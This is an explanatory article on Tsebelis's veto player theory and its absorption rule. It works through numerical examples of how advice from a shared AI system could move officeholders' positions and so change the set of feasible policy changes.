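# Tsebelis's absorption rule and officeholders who share an AI adviser

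## What is the absorption rule?

Veto player theory, a framework in comparative politics, explains how easily a country can change its policies. It identifies the actors who must consent to a change, such as a president, the chambers of a legislature or the parties in a coalition government, and examines how much room their preferences leave for changing the current policy. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed it in the 1990s to compare countries that older classifications separated by whether they had presidential or parliamentary regimes and one or two legislative chambers. Under the absorption rule, Tsebelis leaves out of the count any actor whose veto adds no constraint because that actor would accept whatever the other veto holders accept.

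Presidents, legislators and other officeholders may now take advice from the same AI system, and their positions may move together as a result. The constitution would then list the same vetoes as before, but under the absorption rule fewer of them might constrain policy. Whether this follows depends on the criterion for absorption, and Tsebelis has given two versions of the rule.

### Vetoes, positions and the room for change

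*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before a policy can change. Institutional veto players get their veto from the constitution. In the United States, they are the House, the Senate and the President. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition. Constitutions do not name them, but they can bring down the government if their partners ignore them. The British House of Lords is not a veto player because it can delay a bill but cannot stop it.

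A chamber or a party is a collective veto player, meaning that it decides by a vote of its members. What it will accept depends partly on its cohesion, or how close its members' positions are to one another. Tsebelis shows that a large body voting by majority can often be treated as a single actor near its centre, and the examples below treat each chamber as one actor.

The status quo, written q, is the policy now in force or, strictly, the policy that would apply if the veto players agreed on nothing. If a country's law carries the old budget forward, for example, q is last year's budget. Each actor has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to that point.

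Suppose a payroll levy stands at 2 per cent of wages. The House wants 4 per cent, the President 6 and the Senate 8. The House's ideal rate is two points from the status quo, so it accepts any rate above 2 and below 6. Likewise, the President accepts any rate between 2 and 10, and the Senate any rate between 2 and 14. All three accept the rates between 2 and 6. These rates are the winset of the status quo, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to it.

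If the levy were 5 per cent, the House would want a cut and the Senate a rise, so the winset would be empty. The same is true of every rate from 4 to 8. Those rates make up the unanimity core, the set of policies that no proposal can replace when all the veto players must agree. It is also called the Pareto set, which Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, describes as the policies that nobody could change without leaving at least one player worse off. The core depends only on the players' positions, while the winset also depends on the status quo. A smaller winset and a larger core tend to go together, but *tsebelis veto players*, adambrown.info's reading notes on Tsebelis's later book, overstates the link in calling them "essentially the same thing".

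Policy stability is the difficulty of changing the status quo. Tsebelis measures it by the size of the winset, the set of policies that can defeat the status quo. When the winset is larger, the status quo is easier to replace, and it is more likely that one of the alternatives also satisfies some outside constraint. A small winset contains only policies close to the present one, so any change will be slight, and if changing the law takes effort, the players may not bother. A large winset allows change but does not guarantee it. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) argues that many veto players who are far apart will produce stability, while a few may or may not produce change. He does not hold that stability is good or bad, since people who like the status quo will want it to be hard to change.

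The policy adopted from the winset depends on who is the agenda setter, the actor who chooses the proposal that the others must accept or reject. The levy goes to 4 per cent if the House makes the offer and to just under 6 per cent if the Senate does.

### From identical players to players in between

If we take away the President's veto and change nothing else, the House still refuses any rate of 6 or more, the Senate still refuses any cut, and the winset still runs from 2 to 6. The President's consent was legally required but did not affect the winset. The same would be true of any President whose ideal rate lay between the House's 4 and the Senate's 8.

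The absorption rule of 1995 would still have counted this President as a separate veto player. Under that version, two chambers with identical composition counted as one veto player. Tsebelis had in mind upper houses that had become duplicates of the lower house, as in Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, and he applied the same test to presidents. Two institutions "with different political compositions" remained two players.

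Five years later he widened the rule. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) places three parties on a line. If parties 1 and 3 already have vetoes, giving one to party 2, which stands between them, does not change the set of possible outcomes. Party 2 is then a "mute" veto player, and 1 and 3 absorb it. The same holds for any number of parties between them. In any number of policy dimensions, a veto player is absorbed if its ideal point lies in the Pareto set of the others. Tsebelis notes in a footnote that under the earlier version, a player located between two others still counted.

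Tsebelis states the same idea more loosely in the introduction to the 2002 book, where he writes that the number of veto players falls if one of them is located "among" the others. He warns that simply counting veto players may therefore mislead, because many of them may be absorbed. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS*, first repeats the shorthand that more veto players make change harder, then corrects it in a footnote, noting that adding a veto player never makes change easier but sometimes has no effect.

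The levy example shows that the number of veto players alone can mislead. Suppose a President who wants 3 per cent replaces the one who wants 6. The new President accepts only rates between 2 and 4, so the winset shrinks to half its former length. The House, at 4, now lies between the President at 3 and the Senate at 8, so they absorb it. The effective veto players, those left after removing the absorbed ones, were the House and the Senate and are now the President and the Senate. There are still two, although the room for change has halved. On a line there can never be more than two, since only the outermost positions matter.

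### The proof

Tsebelis proves the general rule by contradiction, using an argument he credits to Macartan Humphreys. Let S be a set of veto players, and let A be another veto player whose ideal point lies in the Pareto set of S. Suppose that S does not absorb A. Adding a veto player can only remove policies from the winset, so there must be some policy X that every member of S prefers to the status quo q, while A prefers q to X.

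The line perpendicular to the segment from q to X at its midpoint separates the points nearer to X from the points nearer to q. Points on the line are equally far from both. (With three policy dimensions the line becomes a plane, and with more a hyperplane, but the argument is the same.) The members of S all prefer X, so their ideal points lie on X's side. A prefers q, so A's ideal point lies on q's side.

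From this Tsebelis concludes, skipping a step, that A is outside the Pareto set of S. If A's ideal point were the policy in force, moving the policy straight towards the dividing line would bring it nearer to every member of S, because they are all on the other side of the line. They would therefore all vote for the move. A policy that they would all agree to replace is not in their Pareto set. But the argument assumed that A's ideal point is in that set, so no such X can exist, and A never rejects anything that S accepts.

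In Tsebelis's 1995 article, legislators decide on two budgets, defence and social security. Suppose each budget is scored from 0 to 10, three coalition parties hold vetoes, and the status quo is 8 on both. A rival policy, X, sets both at 4. The table lists the three parties, then two possible presidents.

| Player | Ideal point (defence, social security) | Distance to q (8, 8) | Distance to X (4, 4) | Prefers |
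|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | (1, 1) | 9.9 | 4.2 | X |
| Party 2 | (7, 1) | 7.1 | 4.2 | X |
| Party 3 | (1, 7) | 7.1 | 4.2 | X |
| President A | (3, 3) | 7.1 | 1.4 | X |
| President B | (9, 5) | 3.2 | 5.1 | q |

The dividing line here is the set of points where the two scores add up to 12. The parties and President A are below it, and President B is above it. The Pareto set of the three parties is the triangle with their ideal points at its corners. President A is inside the triangle and is redundant for X and every other policy the parties might agree on, even though none of them shares A's position. President B is outside the triangle and can block policies the parties agree on.

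The proof depends on the assumption that preferences follow distance. Ganghof, a political scientist who reviewed the literature in 2003, points out that this is a strong assumption, because it means that all players give each policy dimension equal weight. The theory also rules out side payments, in which one player buys another's consent with a favour elsewhere. Suppose two parties have their ideal points at (4, 1) and (6, 1), a president stands midway at (5, 1), and the status quo is (5, 8). Both parties would accept a move to (6, 2), which cuts social security from 8 to 2 and raises defence from 5 to 6. A president who weighed the two budgets equally would also agree. A president who cared only about defence would refuse, because the status quo already provides the ideal defence budget, so the parties would not absorb the president's veto even though the president stands between them.

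Ganghof adds that without such assumptions one could say almost nothing general about the importance of veto players, because even a large number could agree easily if each cared about a different dimension. Tsebelis defends the ban on side payments similarly in his 2002 introduction. Players sometimes accept a policy they dislike in return for a promise on another issue, but if the analysis allows such bargains, nearly every outcome becomes acceptable to somebody. These reasons seem reasonable for a theory meant to cover many countries, but they are weaker grounds for relying on absorption in a single case, where one would want to know whether the player in the middle cares about the same things as the players around it.

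### Counting in practice

The 2000 paper turns the rule into a procedure with three steps:

1. List the institutional veto players.
2. Where an institution has a stable majority, replace it with the party or parties that make up the majority.
3. Apply the absorption rule and remove the redundant players.

The second step can raise the number of veto players. A parliament in which any majority might form counts as one collective veto player, but if the same three parties always govern together, each party must agree to any change and the parliament counts as three.

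France is the clearest example. The president there cannot veto ordinary laws, so the 1995 article does not count the president as a veto player. But the president can refuse to sign ordinances, which are legislation that the government issues itself, and is a veto player when the government uses them. Suppose the governing majority consists of two parties at 6 and 8 on a left-right scale, and the status quo is at 4. Both parties accept any policy between 4 and 8. A president from their own camp, at 7, also accepts all of these, so the parties absorb the president, and it makes no political difference whether the government legislates by ordinance or by law. A president from the opposing camp, at 3, accepts only policies between 2 and 4, so no change to the status quo satisfies all three players.

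Something close to this happened under François Mitterrand, a Socialist president who faced a right-wing majority in parliament. When he refused to sign the government's ordinances, the majority introduced the same measures as bills, which he could not veto. In Tsebelis's terms, this reduced the number of veto players. In the numerical example, the president drops off the list at step one, and the winset again runs from 4 to 8.

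To apply the rule to the United States, Tsebelis has to imagine homogeneous, disciplined parties. If one such party held the House, the Senate and the presidency, there would be one veto player, and if it held two of the three, there would be two. Real American majorities shift from bill to bill, so step two does not apply, and he keeps three veto players whose distance from one another varies over time. They may be close, as in 1993 and 1994, without being identical. He sets aside the filibuster and veto overrides here.

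In both countries, party membership is used as a proxy for policy position. A president "from the same majority" counts as absorbed, but strictly this requires the president's ideal point to lie among those of the majority's members. If the coalition parties stand at 6 and 8 and their own president stands at 5, the president still constrains them, because any status quo between 5 and 6 will stay in place even though both parties want to move away from it.

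The 1995 article also offered a rule of thumb that parties should count as distinct, while institutions may be absorbed. Under proportional representation, two parties that agree on some issues will stress their differences on others to win votes, so near-identical parties are rare. Institutions face no comparable pressure to differ, since the same parties can fill both chambers. If the parliamentary groups match in the two chambers, the number of veto players equals the number of parties the coalition needs.

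This advice fits the older rule, which depended only on sameness. The newer rule undermines it, because a party can differ considerably from its partners and still lie between them. The 2000 paper gives the example of a socialist party joining a coalition of social democrats and communists. If the socialists stand between the other two, their veto adds nothing. Germany is a harder case. In 1995 Tsebelis counted three veto players there when the opposition controlled the upper house: the two governing parties and the opposition. He also placed the small Free Democratic Party, which was in most governments of the period, between the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats. On a single left-right line, the two big parties would absorb it under the later rule, leaving two veto players. Yet the 2000 paper gives Germany "two or three". Three is defensible if the Free Democrats are off the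 line between the larger parties once a second issue is added, but that depends on the parties' positions, which a list of parties doesn't show.

### Where courts stand

Tsebelis limits his basic count of veto players to institutions and parties because every democracy has them. He leaves out courts, army officers and powerful ministers because they hold a veto in some countries and not in others. He expects anyone studying a single country to add the actors who hold a veto there. These can include individuals, and he mentions a chairman of the US Senate's armed services committee who blocked nominations and policies under two presidents.

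Tsebelis counts a court as a veto player when it interprets the constitution, because ordinary legislation cannot overturn the result. The 1995 article likens a requirement of judicial approval to an additional chamber of the legislature. After the French left won power in 1981, the Constitutional Council was the only veto player still acting for the previous majority, and parliament began copying the language of the Council's decisions into its bills so that the Council would not strike them down.

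A court has no veto when it interprets an ordinary statute, because the legislature can respond with a new one, but the court may still have plenty of freedom. If the House prefers a levy of 4 per cent and the Senate prefers 8, a court could read the levy law as requiring any rate from 4 to 8, and the veto players could not agree to change it. The wider the unanimity core, the more freedom a court has. Tsebelis uses this to explain why the US Supreme Court could lead on school desegregation and the right to privacy.

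Ganghof lists the status of courts among the unsolved problems in telling real veto players from merely influential actors. Tsebelis's distinction does not fully settle it, since he notes that a court may choose whether to rest a decision on the constitution or on a statute. Where a court does have a veto, absorption should still apply. A constitutional court whose position lies among those of the other veto players will not strike down anything they all want.

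### Composition and position

When a president and the leaders of a legislature consult the same AI system, they may come to agree more, but the chambers keep the same members from the same parties. The 1995 rule compares who sits in each institution, so this agreement cannot change the number of veto players.

The later rule compares ideal points, which can move without an election. Suppose the French president at 3, who faced a majority with parties at 6 and 8, comes to favour a policy at 6.5 after months of advice from the AI system the parties also use. The parties stay where they were. The president belongs to the same party and owes the office to the same voters, but the parties now absorb the president's veto. With the status quo at 4, the winset was empty and now runs from 4 to 8. It grows because the president moved, since a president who had been between the parties all along would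 not have blocked anything. Convergence among veto players usually enlarges the winset in this way, but the size of the effect depends on who moves and where.

Veto player theory does not account for how such a move might come about. It takes preferences as given, at least during a decision. Ganghof explains that it must, because an analyst who could not track constantly changing preferences could not tell whether an actor accepted a proposal because it lacked power or because it had changed its mind. From outside, a president who signs a bill because an adviser was persuasive looks the same as one who signs because a veto would achieve nothing. Applying the rule to officeholders with a common adviser requires knowing their positions after the advice, and evidence about those positions has to come from research on the advice itself.

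## What happens to the winset when shared advice brings veto players closer?

Suppose several veto players consult the same AI system, and each then moves from its own position towards the policy the system recommends. The recommended policy is the adviser's position, a, and the share of the distance that a player moves is the advice weight, w. A player ignores the advice if w = 0 and adopts it fully if w = 1. Tsebelis's model can then show which policy changes the players would agree to from their new positions.

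Tsebelis did not write about advisers. The worked examples and the general result below are new calculations based on his model, with invented figures. Only experiments can show how large w is in practice, so the examples cover its whole range.

### Two propositions about size and distance

Most of what follows relies on two propositions that Tsebelis set out in 1995. Under Proposition 1, which the proof of absorption already used, the winset does not grow when more players must agree to a change.

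Under Proposition 2, if two players must agree and one moves further from the other along the line that joins them, the winset does not grow. This is not obvious, because a player further from the status quo accepts a wider range of policies. Suppose the status quo is at (0, 0), player A is at (−4, 3) and player B is at (0, 3). B is 3 units from the status quo, so it accepts any policy less than 3 units from its ideal point. In A's direction, that range extends almost to (−3, 3). If B moves to (4, 3), it is 5 units from the status quo and accepts a wider range of policies, but that range now extends only almost to (−1, 3). B has moved 4 units away from A and gained 2 units of reach. Tsebelis argues that the gain in reach can never make up for the move, because one side of a triangle is always shorter than the other two together.

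Proposition 2, read in reverse, means that the winset does not shrink when players approach each other along the line between them. Players who share an adviser also approach each other, but by moving towards the adviser's position, a, which may lie anywhere. The winset can shrink only when a lies off that line or beyond its ends.

### Three veto players and a levy

Take the payroll levy again, with new positions. The levy stands at 4 per cent of wages. The House wants 2 per cent, the Senate 5 and the President 8. All three consult the same AI system, which recommends 7 per cent, and all three give the advice the same weight. Each player's new ideal rate is (1 − w) times its old one plus w times 7:

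- House: 2 + 5w
- Senate: 5 + 2w
- President: 8 − w

For every advice weight w below 1, the House still wants the lowest rate and the President the highest. The unanimity core therefore runs from 2 + 5w to 8 − w, and its length is 6(1 − w). It shrinks by 0.6 points for each 0.1 increase in w.

Before the advice, the House wants to cut the levy and the other two veto players want to raise it, so the winset is empty. The House refuses every rise until its own ideal rate, 2 + 5w, passes the status quo of 4 per cent at w = 0.4. From then on all three want a rise, and the House has the lowest limit on the rise it will accept. On a line, an actor accepts every policy between the status quo and the point equally far beyond its own ideal. Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, calls this interval the actor's preferred-to set. The House's ideal rate is 5w − 2 above the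 status quo, so its interval ends at 10w, and the winset runs from 4 to 10w.

| Advice weight w | House | Senate | President | Length of core | Winset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | empty |
| 0.2 | 3 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 4.8 | empty |
| 0.4 | 4 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 3.6 | empty |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 3 | 4 to 5 |
| 0.75 | 5.75 | 6.5 | 7.25 | 1.5 | 4 to 7.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4 to 10 |

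The players can close 40 per cent of the distance between them and still be unable to change any law. Someone who measured only how similar their views had become would see steady convergence and miss that the law stayed the same at first, though a new one might pass later.

The threshold weight is the distance from the resisting player to the status quo, divided by the distance from that player to the advice. For the House it is (q − 2)/(7 − 2), so the weight must exceed 0.2 if the levy is at 3 per cent and 0.8 if it is at 6. At w = 0.5, rates from 2 up to 4.5 and rates above 7.5 up to 8 become open to change, while those from 4.5 to 7.5 stay locked.

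A winset that has just opened may also be too small to change policy. If legislating takes enough effort that nobody bothers with a change of less than one point, the advice weight must exceed 0.5 before the levy moves.

The way the players make proposals can raise the threshold further. Miller examines a "sincere" legislature, which passes the bill it likes best without thinking ahead to the veto, and shows that the status quo may then survive even though both sides would have preferred some other bill to it. At w = 0.5, a Senate of this kind would propose its ideal rate of 6 per cent. The House, whose ideal rate is 4.5, would rather keep the status quo of 4 and would reject the bill. A Senate that looked ahead would propose just under 5 per cent, and the House would accept. The Senate's favourite rate gets past the House only when w is above 0.625, and the President's only when w is above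 about 0.73.

At w = 1 these differences disappear, because all three players want 7 per cent and any of them would propose it. Tsebelis begins his 1995 analysis with a system in which one person decides everything, so policy follows that person's preferences. When three veto players defer completely to the same adviser, policy follows the adviser's recommendation in the same way. If that recommendation changed from 7 to 6 per cent, none of the players would veto lowering the levy.

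Convergence also reduces the freedom that a wide core gives courts. Yataganas and Tsebelis (2005), in *The Treaty of Nice, the Convention Draft and the Constitution for Europe*, extend the argument to bureaucracies and add that a court or agency whose preferred reading lies outside the core will choose the nearest point inside it. Suppose a court wants to read the levy law as requiring 3 per cent. Without the advice, it can do so. At w = 0.5 the core starts at 4.5, so all three veto players would agree to overrule a reading of 3, and the closest reading that would survive is 4.5. The range of readings that would survive has fallen from 6 points to 3.

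### Which players have to move

In the levy example, the House matters far more than the other two. The Senate starts between the House and the President, so they absorb it. If only the Senate takes the advice, its ideal rate moves from 5 to at most 7, which is still between the other two, so the winset does not change for any status quo. If only the President takes the advice, the top of the core falls from 8 to 8 − w, which could help only if the levy were already above 7 per cent. If the House ignores the advice, no change is possible, however completely the others adopt it, because the House still rejects every rise and the others still reject every cut.

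The House could make policy change possible by itself. If it alone follows the advice, the winset opens at the same threshold of 0.4 and runs from 4 to 10w as before, until w reaches 0.6 and the House reaches the Senate's position at 5 per cent. If the House moves further, it lies between the Senate and the President, and they absorb it. The Senate, which had no effect on the winset at the start, then sets the winset's upper limit at 6 per cent. The number of effective veto players remains two, but the Senate replaces the House as one of them.

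The average weight that players give the advice is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy can change. Suppose the House gives the advice a weight of 0.3 and the other two give it 0.9. The average weight is 0.7 and the core shrinks from 6 points to 3.6, but the levy stays at 4 per cent because the House's preferred levy has risen only to 3.5. If the House instead gives the advice a weight of 0.5 and the others ignore it, the average weight is only about 0.17 and the core shrinks to 3.5 points, about the same as before, yet the players can raise the levy to anything below 5 per cent.

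Tsebelis illustrates the same point in his 1995 article with three players and two issues. One player changes position, but the status quo still cannot be changed because the other two disagree about what should replace it. Change becomes possible only when a player with quite different preferences takes the first player's place. He notes that with more than two issues, the first player's move could have had an effect.

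*An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, a chapter on how hard constitutions are to amend, gives a starker example. Seven legislators stand on a line, and five of them must agree to an amendment. The body then swings so far to the right that three members take up positions nobody held before, but the two furthest to the left do not move. Only provisions between the third legislator's old and new positions, a tiny stretch of the line, become open to amendment. If six must agree, nothing becomes open, because the amendment needs the consent of the second legislator, who has not moved. The swing is large in total, but it barely moves the legislator whose consent is decisive. An AI system that changed the minds of only the officeholders who already favoured reform would likewise have little or no effect.

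### When convergence protects the status quo

So far the adviser has recommended 7 per cent, well above the present levy. The next table keeps the levy at 4 and the players at 2, 5 and 8, and varies only the recommendation. All three players give the recommendation equal weight.

| Recommended rate a | Weight above which change is possible | Winset at w = 0.5 | Winset at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
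| 3 | 0.8 | empty | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | never | empty | empty |
| 5 | 0.67 | empty | 4 to 6 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 10 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 16 |

In every row the core has length 6(1 − w), so the players converge to the same extent. The rows differ in how close the recommendation is to the levy in force. When the system recommends the status quo, the House approaches 4 per cent from below and the other two approach it from above, so they never end up on the same side of it. At w = 1 they all like the present levy best. When the system recommends 3 per cent, the players can agree on a cut once w is high enough. The threshold is twice as high as for a recommendation of 7, because the President, who starts at 8, now has to move furthest.

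The players in these rows had no options before the advice, so it could not remove any. The winset can shrink when the players already agree on the direction of change. If they want 6, 7 and 8 per cent and the levy is still 4, the winset runs from 4 to 8, because the player at 6 rejects anything higher. If the system recommends 5 per cent and all three adopt it, they agree completely, but the winset runs only from 4 to 6, half its former width. At lower weights it runs from 4 to 8 − 2w, so it shrinks gradually as the advice gains influence.

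A recommendation on the far side of the status quo can block a change that every player originally wanted and, if its influence is strong enough, allow a change in the opposite direction. Suppose the same three players, who all wanted to raise the levy, are advised to cut it from 4 to 2 per cent. At w = 0.25 their ideal rates are 5, 5.75 and 6.5, and the winset shrinks to the rates between 4 and 6. At w = 0.5 the lowest ideal rate is exactly 4, and the winset is empty. It stays empty until w passes two-thirds, when the ideal rate of the player who originally wanted 8 drops below 4 and all three favour a cut. If they adopt the advice completely, the winset runs from 0 to 4, which is as long as it was without any advice but on the other side of the status quo.

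A smaller core does not always mean a larger winset. In the example with the recommendation of 5 per cent, the core shrinks from the rates between 6 and 8 per cent to the single rate of 5, and the winset shrinks as well. Yataganas and Tsebelis use the common shorthand that the larger the core, the smaller the winset, but their argument requires one core to contain the other. They draw two sets of veto players, one lying entirely inside the other, and show that the outer set's winset is contained in the inner set's winset wherever the status quo is. They call this relationship "quasi-equivalence". It does not cover the example because the old core did not include the rate of 5.

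It follows from the condition that shared advice cannot shrink the winset if the adviser's position, a, is inside the players' existing core. Suppose all the players preferred a policy X to the status quo before the advice. As in the proof of the absorption rule, their ideal points all lie on X's side of the line that separates the points nearer to X from the points nearer to the status quo. The core, including a, lies on that side too, because it consists of points between the players. A player who moves towards a therefore stays on X's side and still prefers X, so X remains in the winset.

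The test does not require equal weights, so it holds even if the President follows the advice closely and the House barely listens. An AI system that always recommended a compromise among the veto players' existing positions would therefore either enlarge the winset or leave it unchanged. Advice from outside the core can enlarge or shrink it. For the players at 6, 7 and 8, a recommendation of 10 per cent enlarges the winset and one of 5 shrinks it.

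### Two policy dimensions

With two issues, the policies a player prefers to the status quo form a circle around the player's ideal point, with the status quo on its edge. The winset is the area where the players' circles overlap. For two players at the same distance from the status quo, the overlap is a lens with one tip at the status quo and the other at the status quo's mirror image across the line through the players' ideal points.

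If both players are at distance 1 from the status quo and s apart, the area of the lens is

A = 2 arccos(s/2) − (s/2)√(4 − s²),

with the angle in radians. When s = 2, the players are on opposite sides of the status quo and the area is 0. At s = 1.5 it is 0.45, at s = 1 it is 1.23, and at s = 0, where the players want the same policy, it is 3.14, the area of a full circle. For players at distance d from the status quo, the formula becomes

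A = 2d² arccos(s/2d) − (s/2)√(4d² − s²).

As in the levy example, equal steps towards agreement have unequal effects. Reducing the gap from 2 to 1.5 adds 0.45 to the winset's area, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0 adds almost 1.

These figures keep each player's distance from the status quo at 1 while the players approach each other. An adviser would normally change both that distance and the distance between the players. In the next example, the status quo is at (0, 0) and the players are at (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8), so each is at distance 1 from the status quo and they are 1.2 apart. Their winset has an area of 0.89. The next table shows three possible recommendations, all directly above the status quo and equally far from the two players.

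| Adviser's position | Area at w = 0 | Area at w = 0.5 | Area at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.4) | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.89 | 1.29 | 2.01 |
| (0, 1.2) | 0.89 | 2.19 | 4.52 |

At w = 0.5 the players are 0.6 apart in every row, yet the winset's area can fall by more than a quarter or more than double, depending on the recommendation. The recommendation of (0, 0.8) is on the line between the players, which is their core, so the test guarantees that the winset does not shrink. The recommendation of (0, 0.4) lies between that line and the status quo. It moves both players towards the status quo, which shrinks the winset by more than their convergence enlarges it. At full weight the area is always π times the square of the adviser's distance from the status quo, whatever the players' original positions.

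### The same players with a more distant status quo

These cases all follow from one result. If all the players give the advice the same weight, it changes what they can agree on in the same way as moving the status quo away from the adviser's position while the players' positions stay fixed.

A player who starts at x ends at a + (1 − w)(x − a). The advice therefore shortens every player's distance from a by the factor 1 − w, as if someone had redrawn a map of their positions at a smaller scale with a fixed in place. The status quo does not move, because the law is still the law. Now enlarge the whole map around a, status quo included, by the factor 1/(1 − w). The players return to their original positions, and the status quo moves out to

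q′ = a + (q − a)/(1 − w).

Enlarging a map doesn't change which of two points is closer to a third, so each player makes the same choice between any two policies on the enlarged map as on the small one. The winset after the advice is therefore the winset that the original players would have with the status quo at q′, shrunk back towards a by the factor 1 − w.

In the levy example, with q = 4, a = 7 and w = 0.5, the status quo is 3 points below the recommendation. Doubling that distance gives q′ = 1. The original players, at 2, 5 and 8, would all raise a levy of 1 per cent, and the House would accept anything up to 3, so their winset runs from 1 to 3. Halving the distances of these endpoints from 7 gives a winset from 4 to 5, which matches the direct calculation.

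The result holds for any number of players and issues, and it explains the thresholds. As w rises, q′ moves away from a in a straight line, and the policy cannot change while q′ is inside the original core. In the levy example, q′ moves down from 4 and leaves the core at 2, when w = 0.4. For the players at 6, 7 and 8 who receive advice to cut the levy to 2 per cent, q′ moves up from 4. It enters their core at 6 when w = 0.5 and leaves it at 8 when w is two-thirds, so nothing can change between those weights. Since the core is finite and q′ moves without limit as w approaches 1, strong enough shared advice always makes some change possible unless it recommends the status quo.

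If the adviser recommends the status quo, q′ equals q. A policy that was stuck remains stuck, and a non-empty winset shrinks towards the status quo by the factor 1 − w in every direction. At w = 0.5, its length halves if there is one issue, and its area falls to a quarter if there are two.

When all players give the advice the same weight w, they move closer together, but who stands between whom doesn't change for any w below 1. A player whom the others did not absorb before the advice is therefore still not absorbed afterwards. The number of effective veto players stays the same until everyone adopts the advice completely, when it falls to one. In the levy example there are two, the House and the President, both at w = 0 and at w = 0.99. It becomes possible to change the policy because the distance between them has shrunk, even though there are still two of them.

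The budget example that illustrates the proof of absorption shows what this means when there are two issues. The three coalition parties have ideal points at (1, 1), (7, 1) and (1, 7). President B, at (9, 5), prefers the status quo of (8, 8) to the parties' alternative of (4, 4). Suppose an AI system recommends (3, 3) and only the President listens. Once the President gives this advice a weight above 0.25, the President prefers (4, 4) to the status quo and no longer vetoes it. But the parties absorb the President only when the weight reaches 0.75, because at that weight the President's position, (4.5, 3.5), touches the edge of the triangle formed by their ideal points. Between these weights, the President accepts this budget but can still block others.

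If the parties also follow the advice, they do not absorb the President at any weight below 1, because their triangle contracts towards (3, 3) as the President moves. At w = 0.5 the President stands at (6, 4) and accepts (4, 4), but would still reject a budget of (1, 1), which all three parties prefer to the status quo. Absorption through shared advice therefore requires the weights to differ, with the outlying player moving more than the players around it. When all players give the advice equal weight, it affects the winset only through Tsebelis's other variable, the distance between veto players.

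### What the arithmetic assumes

Like the proof of absorption, the examples assume that players prefer outcomes closer to their own positions. In a note to the 1995 article, Tsebelis concedes that a real legislator would also care whether a budget was above or below the preferred figure, but argues that such complications would not affect the logic. For the levy he is largely right. Suppose the House, at 4.5 per cent after the advice, minds a rate above its preferred one twice as much as a rate equally far below it. Its limit falls from 5 per cent to 4.75, and the winset shrinks by a quarter, but the threshold is still 0.4.

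The map argument holds even when players care about different issues, because it requires only that each player's measure of distance scales in proportion to the map. The test for advice from inside the core does not work in this case, because it relies on a single dividing line for all the players. A president who cares only about defence divides the policies differently from a party that weighs defence and social security equally, and a compromise recommendation can then take away options they had before.

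*Institutionen und Vetospieler*, Ganghof and Schulze's German-language account of the theory, describes its pure version as one in which all actors have complete information, behave strictly ideologically and try to bring the law as close as possible to a single ideal point. Officeholders with complete information would have little use for an adviser, so the examples let the advice move the ideal point itself, whether the officeholder has changed goals or now thinks a different levy serves the same goal. The assumption of strictly ideological behaviour matters more. A House that privately came to favour 4.5 per cent might still vote against a rise to deny the President a success, and the levy would then stay at 4 per cent although the winset was not empty.

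Equal weights are a convenient assumption, and the levy example shows how much depends on it. The map works only if every player gives the advice the same weight. If the weights differ, one has to calculate each player's new position separately, and the result depends on how much weight the blocking player gives the advice.

The last assumption is that all the players receive the same recommendation. An AI system may answer differently depending on how the question is worded or what information it has about the person asking. The House's staff might ask how to limit the burden on employers and receive a recommendation of 3.5 per cent, while the President's staff ask how to fund pensions and receive 7. The House's position would then never rise above 3.5, even if it followed the advice completely, and the levy would stay at 4 although both had the same adviser.

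## What changes when the veto player is a chamber that votes?

The levy examples gave the House and the Senate one ideal rate each, but only their members have ideal points. A chamber accepts a bill when enough members prefer it to the status quo. Treating the chamber as one actor does little harm when it decides a single issue by simple majority. If an odd number of members have ideal points on a line and each prefers the nearer of two policies, the policy that the median member prefers always wins, however far apart the other members are. Miller relies on this result, Duncan Black's median voter theorem, to let the median member represent a whole legislature.

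With two issues there is usually no such member. Suppose a committee of three has ideal points for defence and social security of (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 4), and the status quo is (2, 2). An individual whose ideal point was (2, 2) would refuse every change, but the committee would accept a cut in social security to 1, because the first two members prefer it and can outvote the third. A majority can then replace (2, 1) too. The first and third members prefer (1, 1.9) to it, the second and third prefer (2.4, 2.6) to (1, 1.9), and the first two prefer (2, 1) to (2.4, 2.6), so the committee can return to (2, 1).

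### The yolk

A median line divides a chamber so that the members on each side, together with any on the line, form a majority. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. With three or more issues it is a sphere. For the committee of three, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of ideal points, with centre (2, 2) and radius 1.

If d is the distance from the status quo to the centre of the yolk and r is the yolk's radius, every policy that a majority prefers to the status quo lies within d + 2r of the centre. A single actor at the centre would accept only policies within d, so 2r is the most that voting can add to the chamber's reach. The committee's status quo is at the centre, so d is 0 and the bound is 2. Its first two members would accept any cut in social security that stopped short of (2, 0), which is exactly 2 from the centre, so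 the committee comes as close to the bound as possible.

Tsebelis justifies treating chambers as points by noting that the yolk is usually small and tends to shrink as members with distinct positions are added. But the approximation is imperfect. If the House, the Senate and the President were three individuals, no status quo inside the triangle they form could change. Because two of them are chambers, small changes may still get through. Tsebelis uses this to explain why Bill Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed in the 1990s while smaller reforms later passed. The case fits the geometry, but he did not measure the members' positions.

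### Two effects under simple majority

Shared advice draws the members of a chamber closer to one another, as well as drawing the chamber closer to other veto players. If all the members give the advice the same weight w, the radius of the yolk is multiplied by 1 − w, as the distances between veto players were. At w = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 falls to 0.25. If the centre of the yolk stays 3 units from the status quo, the radius of the circle that bounds the winset falls from 4.0 to 3.5.

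Tsebelis's third proposition from 1995 holds that the larger the yolks of the collective veto players, the larger the area that contains the winset, and he concludes that policy stability is then lower. More cohesive chambers have smaller yolks, so they should make policy more stable. The proposition concerns only the area that contains the winset, so greater cohesion tightens the outer limit on policy change but does not always remove options.

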